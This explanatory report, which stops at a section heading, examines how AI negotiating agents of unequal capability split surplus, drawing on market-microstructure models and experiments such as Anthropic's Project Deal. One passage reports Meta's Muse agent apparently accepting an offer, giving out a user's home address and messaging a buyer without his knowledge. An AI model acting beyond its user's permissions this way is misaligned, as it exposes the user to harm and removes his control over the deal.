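# When AI agents of unequal capability negotiate on behalf of users

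## Delegated bargaining, surplus and unequal agents

Delegated bargaining is negotiation in which a person or firm authorises another to make and accept offers on its behalf. Estate agents, lawyers and purchasing managers have long done this work. In the 2020s companies began to offer AI systems that can also write to a counterparty, answer a counter-offer and close a deal. These systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some use stronger models than others, so a buyer's agent may be more or less capable than the seller's. Economists and computer scientists have started to measure who gains from this inequality, and to ask whether older theories about trade between better- and worse-informed people predict the results.

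The *user* is the person or firm for whom an agent bargains. Economists call the user the "principal", a term that *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, applies to both consumers and businesses. A *delegated agent* is an AI system with authority to make and accept offers for a user, and the *agent provider* is the company that supplies it. The *capability gap* is the difference in general ability between the models on the two sides of a negotiation. General ability is how well a model does across many kinds of task, which may or may not carry over to bargaining.

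### One bicycle, two prices

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would accept no less than $40 for it, and a buyer would pay no more than $80. These figures are their *reservation prices*. The $40 difference is the *surplus*, the total amount the two people gain if the bicycle is sold.

If the agreed price is p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − p, so the two gains add up to $40 whatever p is. Each extra dollar of price between $40 and $80 therefore moves one dollar from the buyer to the seller. A side's *surplus share* is the fraction of the total it obtains, which for the seller is (p − 40)/40. At $60 each side gets half, and at $70 the seller gets three-quarters.

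Neither side knows the other's reservation price, so much of haggling consists of hiding one's own and guessing the other's. A bad guess can prevent a deal that both people would have welcomed. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyzes this problem for two agents that follow the same fairness rule but have different estimates of what the good is worth. In the bicycle example, suppose both agents insist on at least half the surplus. The seller's agent estimates that the bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer, so it will not go below $60. The buyer's agent estimates $70, based on what its user has told it, so it will not go above $55. They fail to agree, even though both users would have gained from any price between $40 and $70, even on the lower estimate.

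The limit a user gives an agent may also differ from the user's true reservation price. Someone who would pay $80 may tell the agent to stop at $70, out of caution or in the hope of a harder bargain, and will then lose a deal with a seller who holds out for $75. Researchers can compute surplus shares exactly only in laboratory experiments, where they set the reservation prices themselves. In a real sale, the saving from the asking price is a poor substitute, because the seller may have set that price high to leave room to come down.

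### Finding deals, taking a larger share, avoiding mistakes

A stronger agent can benefit its user by creating surplus, by taking more of the existing surplus, or by making fewer errors. All three leave the user with more money, so they are easy to confuse, but they affect the other party very differently.

Creating surplus is the most benign case. If the buyer never sees the advertisement, the $40 of surplus never exists, and an agent that searches more widely can create it. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to create a good deal of surplus this way, though they base this on economic reasoning, not measurement. An agent can collect and compare many quotes at once for very little money, so people will attempt transactions that would not have been worth their own time. Agents can also create surplus within a negotiation when there is more to settle than price. A contract for garden chairs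 also sets a quantity, and a badly chosen quantity wastes money that the two firms could have divided.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer with private information about demand negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the providers' best models realised 98.9 percent of the largest possible surplus, and the weakest tier realised 91.0 percent.

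Taking a larger share of the surplus does not increase the total. An agent that sells the bicycle for $70 where a weaker one would have got $60 gains its user $10 at the buyer's expense. If both people then upgrade to equally strong agents, the advantage may cancel out, and both will have paid for the upgrade. Liang and Xu found that when they replaced the buyer's GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, a weaker OpenAI model, and left the seller's model unchanged, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. The shift was modest, and when models from different companies negotiated, the more capable one did not reliably take a larger share.

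Errors are outcomes that a user would have refused outright. If the buyer's agent pays $85 for the bicycle, the buyer is $5 worse off than with no deal and the seller is $45 better off, which is more than the whole surplus. If the agent walks away from a seller who would have taken $70, the two sides lose the whole surplus. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, catalogued such errors by having agents negotiate over real cars, electronics and houses. Both agents had the retail price, only the seller's agent had the wholesale cost, and the buyer's budget ranged from 20 percent above retail to 20 percent below wholesale. At the bottom of that range, no price could suit both sides, so the correct result was no deal.

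Some buyers' agents in these trials went over budget, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. Others offered more than the retail price or kept negotiating without progress until time ran out. More subtly, buyers' agents with large budgets gave way sooner, although their instructions were to get the lowest price they could. A user who mentions the $80 might therefore pay more than one who says $60, even if the seller never learns either number. The models in that study, including GPT-3.5 and o3, are several generations old, so its failure rates are out of date, but its list of possible failures is still useful.

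The worst errors appear to decline quickly as models improve. In Liang and Xu's newer figures, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6 percent and the top tier in none. These errors are also the easiest to guard against, because ordinary software can compare a price with a limit before the agent commits. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models. It would stop the $85 purchase but not a purchase at $79, which is within the limit and gives the seller nearly all the surplus.

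### Some terms from economics and finance

The bicycle's $40 and $80 are *private values*. The seller wants to clear the hallway, the buyer needs something to ride to work, and neither would change their figure after learning the other's reasons. A *common value* is the same for everyone, but some people know it better than others. Most goods have both kinds of value. Whether the bicycle's frame has a hairline crack is a question of common value, as is whether a second-hand laptop is faulty.

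*Adverse selection* is the loss that a less-informed party suffers because better-informed parties trade with it mainly when that suits them. Suppose a buyer who cannot spot cracks offers $30 to every bicycle owner in town. Owners of sound bicycles want at least $40 and refuse. Owners who know that their bicycle is cracked, and worth $10 to anyone, accept. The buyer gets only cracked bicycles and loses $20 on each.

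A *market maker* is a dealer who stands ready to buy at one price and sell at a higher one, as a bicycle shop might offer $50 for any decent bicycle and charge $70. The gap between the two prices is the *spread*. It covers the dealer's costs and the dealer's losses to customers who know something the dealer doesn't. Customers with no special knowledge help pay for those losses every time they trade.

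*Order flow* is the stream of customers' orders that a broker controls. Trading firms care whose orders they receive, because an order from someone with no inside knowledge is much safer to fill than one from an expert. An agent provider with millions of users would control something similar if it could decide which sellers its agents approach, or which sellers learn that those users are looking to buy.

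### Where agents already bargain

The best-established use is in contracts between large firms and their small suppliers. Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, the chatbot handles smaller contracts, for equipment Walmart uses rather than goods it sells, and deals with 2,000 suppliers at the same time. Procurement Magazine (July 2026) reported that Walmart had deployed Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. The shipping company Maersk does something similar, according to Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*.

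The usual argument for these systems is that they create deals. Most suppliers never get to negotiate because purchasing departments lack the staff, according to a June article in Procurement Magazine (2026) that was favourable to Pactum. That is probably right, but a new negotiation does not always create new surplus. If a supplier was already selling to Walmart on standard terms and an agent now obtains a discount, Walmart gains what the supplier loses. If the supplier gives the discount in return for faster payment, and needs the cash more than Walmart does, both can gain. The same article reports that 80 percent of Walmart's suppliers preferred negotiating with the agent and considered the outcome fair. However, suppliers cannot see Walmart's reservation price, so their sense of fairness is weak evidence of how the surplus was split.

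Second-hand marketplaces are a newer and potentially huge setting for delegated bargaining. People list 430 million items a month on Facebook Marketplace, according to Meta's *Introducing Seller, an App for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* (2026). In March 2026, Meta (2026) gave sellers there an AI tool that suggests a price and answers buyers who ask whether an item is still available, but the sellers still do the bargaining. In September, Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that the agent can "negotiate on their behalf", for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. It also says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Muse is therefore only partly a delegated agent, since the user makes the final decision on purchases.

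The safeguard may not have worked for Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out his home address and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived late at night. It is unclear whether Muse overstepped its permissions. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) points out that Robb's screenshots cannot settle the question, and quotes a Meta manager as saying that in earlier complaints Muse had followed instructions and asked properly. Robb did not complain about the price. Users also have limits unrelated to money, which they often do not think to state.

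Shopping is the most visible use of these agents, but so far it may involve the least bargaining. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, Meta is the third large company to send shopping agents to retailers' websites, after Google and Microsoft. Most online shops post fixed prices, so an agent helps mainly by finding a cheaper seller. Where prices are negotiable, some users may have more capable agents than others. Meta's agent, Muse, has a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). A more expensive plan does not necessarily include a better negotiator, but price tiers are one obvious way a capability gap could arise between customers of the same company.

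In nearly all of these cases, an agent negotiates with a human. Walmart's agent negotiates with a supplier's staff, and Muse negotiated with a person who wanted a keyboard. *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1*, from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, makes a related distinction. It calls an interaction "one-sided" when a consumer's agent has to use channels that a company built for people, and "two-sided" when the company provides an interface for agents. A one-sided interaction can still take place between two machines, because an agent that writes to an ordinary customer-service address may well get its answer from another machine.

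Publicly known bargains between delegated agents are still mostly experiments. Alibaba has agents for both roles: Accio negotiates with suppliers for buyers, and FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the second-hand site Xianyu. Liang and Xu list both but do not describe the two kinds negotiating with each other. Their examples of agents on both sides are a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations and Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' agents traded real belongings. Commentators expect everyday bargaining between agents to come later. *Agents* (Choudary, 2026) treats agents on the other side of the market as the step after Muse, and *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (Cerca News, 2026) reports that the car-trade commentator Yossi Levi expects buyers' and dealers' agents to negotiate with each other by 2029. One early site, which its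 maker describes in *Hagglebee* (Lane, 2026), already carries classified advertisements that agents post. The evidence about unequal agents therefore comes largely from trials, while the deployments mostly show what happens when an agent negotiates with a person, who may be tired or in a hurry, or may want to see the item first.

Researchers disagree about what decides who gains. Some think a stronger agent is like a professional trader facing an amateur, because it has better information or makes better use of it, and the weaker side loses as theories of adverse selection describe. Others think the split depends mainly on factors bargaining theory has always stressed, such as how long each side can wait, what else it could do, and what its user told it to do, and that the quality of the model is secondary. Researchers also disagree about safeguards. Some of the financial rules for brokers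 who handle customers' orders, and for markets in which some traders are much faster than others, could apply to agent providers. Competition between providers might also protect users without such rules, if it made strong agents cheap enough for everyone. The choice of safeguards depends a good deal on what decides who gains, because rules against exploiting the uninformed will not help much if the weaker side's main problem is that it cannot wait long.

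## The view that a stronger agent acts like a better-informed trader

The comparison between a stronger agent and a professional trader comes from market microstructure, the branch of economics that studies how trading rules and unequal knowledge shape prices. Its best-known models date from 1985 and concern company shares, but they apply to almost any market where an item's value is uncertain, some traders know more about it than others, and no one can tell which traders these are. Markets with AI agents could easily meet these conditions.

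### How hidden quality shrinks a market

The basic idea goes back at least to Akerlof (1970), who asked in *The Market for "Lemons"* what happens when used-car sellers know how good their own cars are and buyers know only the average. In his example, converted to dollars, owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, with every value equally common. Buyers would value each car 50 percent more than its owner does, so every car ought to change hands.

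Suppose the going price is $1,500. Owners who value their cars above that keep them, so the cars on sale are worth $750 to their owners on average and $1,125 to buyers. A buyer who understands this won't pay $1,500. If the price drops to $1,125, the best remaining cars leave the market, and the average car on sale is then worth about $844 to a buyer. The same problem arises at any price p, because the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner and only 0.75p to a buyer. Nobody trades, and the two sides lose gains that would have averaged $500 a car.

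The collapse happens because sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof notes that trade goes ahead if both sides have the same imperfect estimate of each car. A marketplace could therefore get worse if sellers' agents learned to spot faults and buyers' agents did not.

Complete collapse is an extreme case, though. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) works through a milder one, in which an item is equally likely to be of low quality or of twice that quality. The seller knows which and names a single price. The buyer and seller also differ in how much they care about quality. In one equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy alone, they realise two-thirds of the possible gains. Hidden quality accounts for only a small part of the loss. A quarter of the gains would be lost even if the buyer could see the quality, because the seller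 would have to name one price without knowing how keen the buyer was, and would sometimes set it too high.

Durvasula and Roughgarden's other example can turn out much worse. The seller learns only whether the item is among the worst, say the bottom tenth. Buyers may assume that anyone willing to sell has learned that their item is in that group, and then owners of better items cannot get a price they would accept. Only the worst items sell, and at most 1 percent of the possible gains from trade are realized. The same market also has equilibria in which trade goes reasonably well, so a small difference in knowledge can eliminate most of the gains but does not always do so.

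### The dealer's $330 and $270

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, model a market maker who buys from sellers and sells to buyers. The market maker could be a dealer in one model of second-hand laptop. Each laptop will turn out to be worth $400, or $200 if the model has a design fault, and the two cases are equally likely. Thirty percent of the dealer's customers already know which case is true, so they buy if the laptops are worth $400 and sell if they are worth $200. The other 70 percent buy or sell at random, for reasons such as a new job or a need for cash. The dealer cannot tell the customers apart, and competition keeps the dealer's average profit at zero.

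A dealer who forgot about the informed customers would buy and sell at the average value, $300. To find the right selling price, the "ask", call it A. The next customer is an informed buyer with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the dealer then loses 400 − A. The next customer is an uninformed buyer with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the dealer then gains A − 300 on average. The dealer breaks even when

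0.15 × (400 − A) = 0.35 × (A − 300),

which gives A = $330. The same calculation for the dealer's buying price, the "bid", gives $270.

A customer's wish to buy is evidence that the laptops are sound. It raises the chance of that from 50 to 65 percent, and at those odds a laptop is worth $330 on average. The dealer therefore asks $330, which will still be the right price after the customer agrees to buy.

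The informed customers' profits come entirely from the uninformed customers. In 100 trades, the 30 informed customers make $70 each and the 70 uninformed customers lose $30 each, so the gains and losses both total $2,100. The two groups never trade with each other directly; the money moves between them through the dealer's prices.

Glosten and Milgrom prove that the spread widens when informed traders become more numerous or their information improves. If half the customers are informed, the dealer must ask $350 and bid $250. If 30 percent are informed and they are right only 80 percent of the time, the dealer need only ask $318 and bid $282.

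Suppose now that uninformed customers no longer trade at any price. Buyers will pay at most $340, and sellers will take no less than $260. They stay in the market as long as no more than 40 percent of customers are informed. Above that share, the dealer needs a wider spread than they will accept. Once they leave, the dealer can only lose money, so it stops quoting prices. A buyer who would have paid $340 for a laptop worth $300 on average then can't buy one.

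Glosten and Milgrom add that a closed market tends to stay closed, because dealers learn from trades and a closed market has none. While trade continues, each purchase or sale moves the dealer's estimate closer to the true value, and the spread eventually shrinks. Markets in one-off items have less of this protection, since a family selling its only laptop learns little from the sale that would help it next time.

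### Kyle's informed trader and the crowd

In Glosten and Milgrom's market, informed customers trade one unit at a time. In Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), an informed trader chooses how much to buy, knowing that a large order will push up the price.

In the one-period version, v is the true value of the item. Before trading, everyone else knows only that v has an average of p₀ and a standard deviation of σᵥ, which measures how uncertain the value is. "Noise traders", who have no special knowledge, order a random total quantity u, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σᵤ. A negative order is a sale. Both v and u follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The informed trader sees v, but not u, and orders a quantity x. Market makers see only the total, x + u, and set the price at their best estimate of v given that total:

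p = p₀ + λ(x + u).

The number λ is the *price impact*, the amount by which one extra unit ordered moves the price.

The informed trader expects to make x(v − p₀ − λx). This is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), an order that moves the expected price exactly halfway to the true value. Market makers anticipate this strategy when they judge how much an order reveals. The statistically best estimate gives λ = βσᵥ²/(β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²), where β = 1/(2λ) is the number of units the informed trader orders per dollar of mispricing. Solving the two equations together gives

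λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ).

The informed trader's expected profit is σᵥσᵤ/2. The noise traders' expected loss is λσᵤ², which comes to the same amount.

Suppose p₀ is $300, σᵥ is $40 and σᵤ is 10 laptops. Then λ is 40/20, or $2 per laptop. If the laptops are worth $340 each, the informed trader orders 10 and expects to pay $320 each, for a profit of $200. The average profit over all possible values is also $200 (40 × 10/2), and the noise traders together lose the same amount on average.

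If the noise doubles, so that σᵤ is 20, price impact halves to $1. The informed trader then orders 20 laptops, still at an expected $320, and makes twice the profit. Kyle calls the noise traders' orders "camouflage". If the market makers could recognise the informed order and work out v from it, they would charge $340 and the informed trader would make no profit.

### From a crowd to two bargainers

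These models involve dealers and many traders, while a negotiation may have only two parties. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) applies the same reasoning to bargaining between two traders, and its model is probably the closest of the classics to a negotiation between unequal agents. Its traders differ in expertise, the ability to judge quickly and accurately what something is worth.

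In a simple example, a laptop is worth either $400 or $200 to its seller, with equal probability. It is worth $60 more to the buyer in either case, so a sale always creates a surplus of $60. The buyer knows these values and odds but not which kind of laptop it is, and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller has an adviser who judges which kind it is, and the buyer knows how reliable the adviser is.

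If the adviser is only guessing, the buyer offers $300 and keeps the whole surplus. If the adviser is right 60 percent of the time, the seller values the laptop at $320 after a good report and $280 after a bad one. The buyer can offer $320, which the seller always accepts, and keep $40 on average, or offer $280, which the seller accepts half the time, and average $30. So the buyer offers $320. The seller gains $20 from the adviser's expertise because the seller might refuse a lower offer, even though the seller accepts $320 after either report.

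With an adviser who is right 65 percent of the time, the seller gets $330, or half the surplus. Above that accuracy, the high offer becomes too expensive for the buyer. If the adviser is right 70 percent of the time, the buyer does better to offer $260 and accept that half the sales will fail, which reduces the seller's average gain to zero.

How accurate an adviser can be before trade suffers depends on how uncertain the item's value is. If the laptop might be worth $500 or $100, with the surplus still $60, trade starts to break down once the adviser is right more than 57.5 percent of the time. An adviser who is right 60 percent of the time, who earned the seller $20 in the earlier example, now causes half the deals to fail.

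### Which agent plays which part

An agent can be better informed without having secret information. Glosten and Milgrom write that their informed traders may simply be "particularly skillful in processing public information", which is the best argument for applying their model to AI agents. Two agents can read the same advertisement for a laptop, and only one may recognise from the serial number that it belongs to a faulty batch. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) already uses Akerlof's used car to explain how unequal information can defeat AI agents, however well they process information. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, argues that the party who stands ready to trade bears the adverse selection in marketplaces of agents, just as dealers did.

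The weaker agent resembles an uninformed customer if its user needs a laptop today and it accepts any price that looks normal, but it resembles a dealer if it publishes a standing offer to pay $290 for any laptop of that model. If news of the design fault breaks while the offer is still open, faster agents will sell to it at the outdated price. Fast trading algorithms create the same problem.

A stronger agent might judge quality better, as with the serial number, or it might read contract terms better. Suppose a seller's draft contract excludes the battery from the warranty, and this exclusion costs the average buyer $25. One agent notices and asks for $25 off, while another agrees to the full price. Like a hidden fault, the clause makes the purchase worth less than it appears, and the seller knows it. Glosten and Milgrom's reasoning applies fairly directly to both skills.

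A stronger agent might also work out the other side's reservation price. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, trained ordinary prediction programs on the offers and timing in simulated negotiations. The programs estimated the hidden budget to within 5 percent of its possible range in 82 to 83 percent of cases, against about 10 percent for a simple guess. This is close to a worst case, because the simulated negotiator followed a fixed formula that raised its offers to its full budget by the last round. An agent can reduce the leak by varying its offers at random, which lowered accuracy to between 33 and 40 percent in Rani's simulations.

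However, the analogy with trading is weaker when the stronger agent knows the other side's reservation price than when it knows that a laptop is faulty. A reservation price largely reflects private value. The bicycle buyer who pays $79 when willing to pay up to $80 is still $1 better off than with no deal. Someone who pays $330 for a laptop worth $200 ends up $130 worse off, and only this buyer has suffered adverse selection. Better knowledge of private values can even make possible deals that a bad guess would have prevented. The trading models therefore fit best where the stronger agent is better at judging quality or terms.

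They also assume that informed traders make the most of what they know, but AI agents often do not. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, they told one side the other's reservation price. Under standard theory, the informed side should then take most of the surplus, but it took between 28 and 42 percent across all five models and in both roles. The uninformed agents named more ambitious prices, and the informed agents moved towards them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, similarly studied negotiations over several issues at once. Agents that received information about their partner's preferences understood it early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers heavily influenced the final terms.

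A stronger agent may be one that can use information, whoever supplies it. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a simulated counterpart with fixed rules and a hidden reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance. In negotiations where a deal was possible, the models' average share of the surplus ranged from 19 to 69 percent. When the researchers then revealed the hidden facts, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 improved enough to essentially match the best strategy the researchers could compute, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, barely improved.

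Opus 4.7 was also one of the models that failed to profit from inside knowledge in the trials by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, perhaps because its opponent there was another language model with an ambitious opening price. How well a model uses its knowledge seems to depend a good deal on its opponent. None of these trials gave one side better knowledge of a common value, such as a hidden fault, so they weaken the analogy only for other kinds of knowledge, where it was already weakest.

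### Five predictions

If a stronger agent does act like a better-informed trader, five things should follow.

1. The weaker side's losses rise with the capability gap and with the share of strong agents among its counterparts. In the laptop market, uninformed customers lose $10 a trade when a tenth of customers are informed and $30 when three-tenths are. A proper test has to count all of a weak agent's deals, including those with other weak agents, because defensive prices spoil those too. Each strong agent's gain is a poor measure: it falls from $70 to $50 a trade as the informed share rises from 30 to 50 percent.

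2. A weaker side that knows its position quotes defensively or refuses to trade. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer knows how many customers are informed. A dealer who didn't know would quote $300 both ways and lose $100 to every informed customer. A weak agent that makes the same offers whoever it faces would be in that position, and its user would do worse than the theory predicts. An agent with a single laptop to buy also has no stream of uninformed customers from whom to recover its losses, so its best defence may be a low offer, an inspection or a refusal.

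3. Some mutually beneficial trades vanish. This should happen most where the possible differences in quality are large compared with the surplus. The models disagree widely about how much trade disappears. In Akerlof's example it is all of it, in Glode and colleagues' it is half once expertise passes the limit, and in Durvasula and Roughgarden's milder example hidden quality destroys only about 8 percent of the possible gains. Agents might also ease the problem. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which simulates markets for expert services with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on both sides, raises the possibility that they could set prices and form expectations well enough to keep such markets going.

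4. Strong agents gain by hiding their strength. In Kyle's model the informed trader's whole profit depends on market makers not recognising the order. Bargaining complicates this, because in Glode and colleagues' example the seller with the 60 percent adviser gets $320 only because the buyer knows about the adviser. Chaderina and Glode go further. Their model explains why traders often seek out the most expert dealers, even though dealing with an expert carries a serious risk of adverse selection. The prediction is therefore safest for very strong agents in anonymous markets. A moderately strong agent may do better to advertise.

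5. Better-informed traders add no surplus themselves. In the laptop market and in Kyle's, their gains match other traders' losses dollar for dollar. This is the prediction most open to doubt, because it depends on what the knowledge is for. Glode and colleagues say openly that they assume expertise has no social value and do not try to prove it. Akerlof's own article contains a counterexample, the merchant who can identify good cars and guarantee them, and who earns a living from sales that would otherwise never happen. An agent that can certify a laptop as sound, and whose word buyers have reason to trust, would create surplus in the same way. An agent with the same skill that keeps quiet and buys only the underpriced laptops would mostly be taking other people's money.

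## Experiments in which stronger models got better terms

The ideal test of whether a stronger agent gains at a weaker one's expense would have the same people trade the same things several times and change only the model that bargains for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran almost exactly this test with its own staff in December 2025. Its *Project Deal* (2026) is probably the best evidence so far that a better model gets better terms, because the goods were real, their owners wanted to sell them, and chance decided who got the weaker agent.

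### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and at what price, what they hoped to buy, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agents' instructions. The agents then traded on Slack, an office messaging service, where a program picked them in random order to advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents did not consult their users again.

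Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market's deals would be carried out, and the employees learned which one only after a survey. It was an all-Opus market, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in the items their agents had sold.

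One employee was selling a folding bicycle that needed repairs. With Opus as the seller's agent, the asking price was about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. With Haiku as the seller's agent, the same buyer bought it for $38. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent had opened by saying it could spend up to $100, but the seller's agent does not seem to have exploited this.

A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 and then lowered its price. The asking prices differed by $20, which is two-thirds of the $30 difference in sale prices.

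Anthropic picked these examples because they are striking. The average differences, which the table gives with their p-values, are much smaller. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What Anthropic compared | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
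|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when the user sold | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when the user bought | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Price of 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |

The mean price was $20.05, so using Opus earned a seller about 13 percent of that price and saved a buyer about 12 percent. These effects add up when the agents are unequal. A Haiku user buying from an Opus user pays about $5.13 more than an Opus user buying the same item from a Haiku user. That difference is a quarter of the mean price.

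If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, however, the two effects nearly cancel. The seller's better agent raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents. The price benefit of a better agent in this market therefore came almost entirely from having one when the other person did not.

### Why $24.18 and $18.63 are weaker evidence

Anthropic also reports that items sold for $24.18 on average when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and for $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 penalty for buying with Haiku given in the table, but the two averages cover different items. If Opus agents happened to sell Haiku agents a few more bicycles and fewer ping-pong balls, the average would rise even if every buyer got the same terms.

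A few expensive items, such as bicycles, would be enough to explain the whole discrepancy between $5.55 and $2.45. The four markets produced 782 deals, so the two mixed ones probably had about 390, and about a quarter of those would pair an Opus seller with a Haiku buyer. In a group of about 100 deals, replacing four items at the experiment's median price of $12 with four $90 items raises the average price by $3.12.

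The estimates in the table avoid the problem by comparing sales of the same item. Anthropic used a regression that gives each item its own baseline price and allows for general differences between the markets. Only the 161 items that sold more than once provide information about the models. The bicycle contributes only the $27 difference between its two sale prices.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the comparison is still not perfectly fair because the agents themselves decided which items sold, and to whom. Anthropic warns that if Opus agents found better opportunities, its estimates might overstate the effect of the model on prices. Suppose a Haiku agent sells a lamp for $15 to the first person who asks, while an Opus agent looks around and finds someone who badly wants a lamp and pays $20. The Opus user gets $5 more because the agent found a better buyer, even if it was no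 better at haggling. The estimates could also understate the effect if Haiku sold difficult items only when an unusually generous buyer came along, since its recorded prices would then be misleadingly high.

The number of deals doesn't have this problem, because Anthropic can count deals for everyone, including people who sold nothing. Two extra deals is a lot, since the average participant took part in between five and six per market. But the method compares each person's results across the two mixed markets, so it uses only people who had a different model in each, and Anthropic counts 28 of them.

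It is also unclear whether the extra deals increased the market's total. If an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, the deal goes to a different user and the total stays the same. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. One of those three was also all-Opus, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that adding weaker agents reduces trade. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore have come from reaching good deals sooner.

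As in any real sale, nobody can tell from these dollar figures what share of the surplus each side got. An extra $2.68 for the seller is a large part of the surplus if the buyer would have paid $5 above the seller's limit, but a small part if the buyer would have paid $50 above it. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, using money from their employer, and Anthropic did not set out to make the market competitive. Strangers with more at stake might exploit a weak agent more aggressively or watch their own agents more closely.

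### People with the weaker agent did not notice

After the trading, Anthropic asked participants to score the fairness of the deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal was even and a score near either end meant one of the two people had got a bad deal. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Users were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, by 0.22 points out of 7, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.378).

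Participants also saw what they would have bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results, without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result (p = 0.345). Real customers would have less information to judge by, since somebody who sells a bicycle for $38 does not normally find out that another agent would have got $65 from the same buyer.

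People with worse agents may lose money without ever complaining. Anthropic draws roughly this conclusion, and it is plausible, but the survey of 28 people is too small to prove it. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer the Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant. The actual preference of 17 to 11 is consistent both with most people noticing nothing and with a modest majority noticing something.

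The questions may have missed the disadvantage for other reasons. People were ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone who got a book they had long wanted may not mind paying $3 too much for it. The average fairness score might also hide perceived unfairness, since it could still come out near 4 if some people thought one deal was unfair to the buyer and others thought another was unfair to the seller.

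Even so, satisfaction is a poor guide to how well an agent bargains. A provider that looked only at its ratings would have had little reason to replace Haiku. In the same survey, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for a service like this.

### Telling the agent to be tough

Some employees asked their agents to be nice, because they would see these people at work. Others wanted their agents to haggle hard and start with very low offers. Claude read the interviews and marked which users had asked for an aggressive agent, and Anthropic then checked whether those users' results differed.

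Anthropic found little evidence that aggressive buyers or sellers got better terms. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 (p = 0.275). Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item (p = 0.43), and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more (p = 0.778). None of these last three differences is statistically significant.

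Instructions may still matter. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the employees chose their own instructions, and people who want a tough agent may own different things or value them differently. With only 69 people, the experiment could also have missed an effect of a dollar or two. And "be aggressive" is only one instruction, possibly a bad one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with more than 180,000 negotiations in which entrants competed by writing the agents' instructions, and warm agents did well. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but failed to reach a deal more often, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

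The agents in Project Deal did follow instructions about style. When one user asked for the manner of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, the agent used it in every message. But the agents lacked knowledge of their users, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### A market for books

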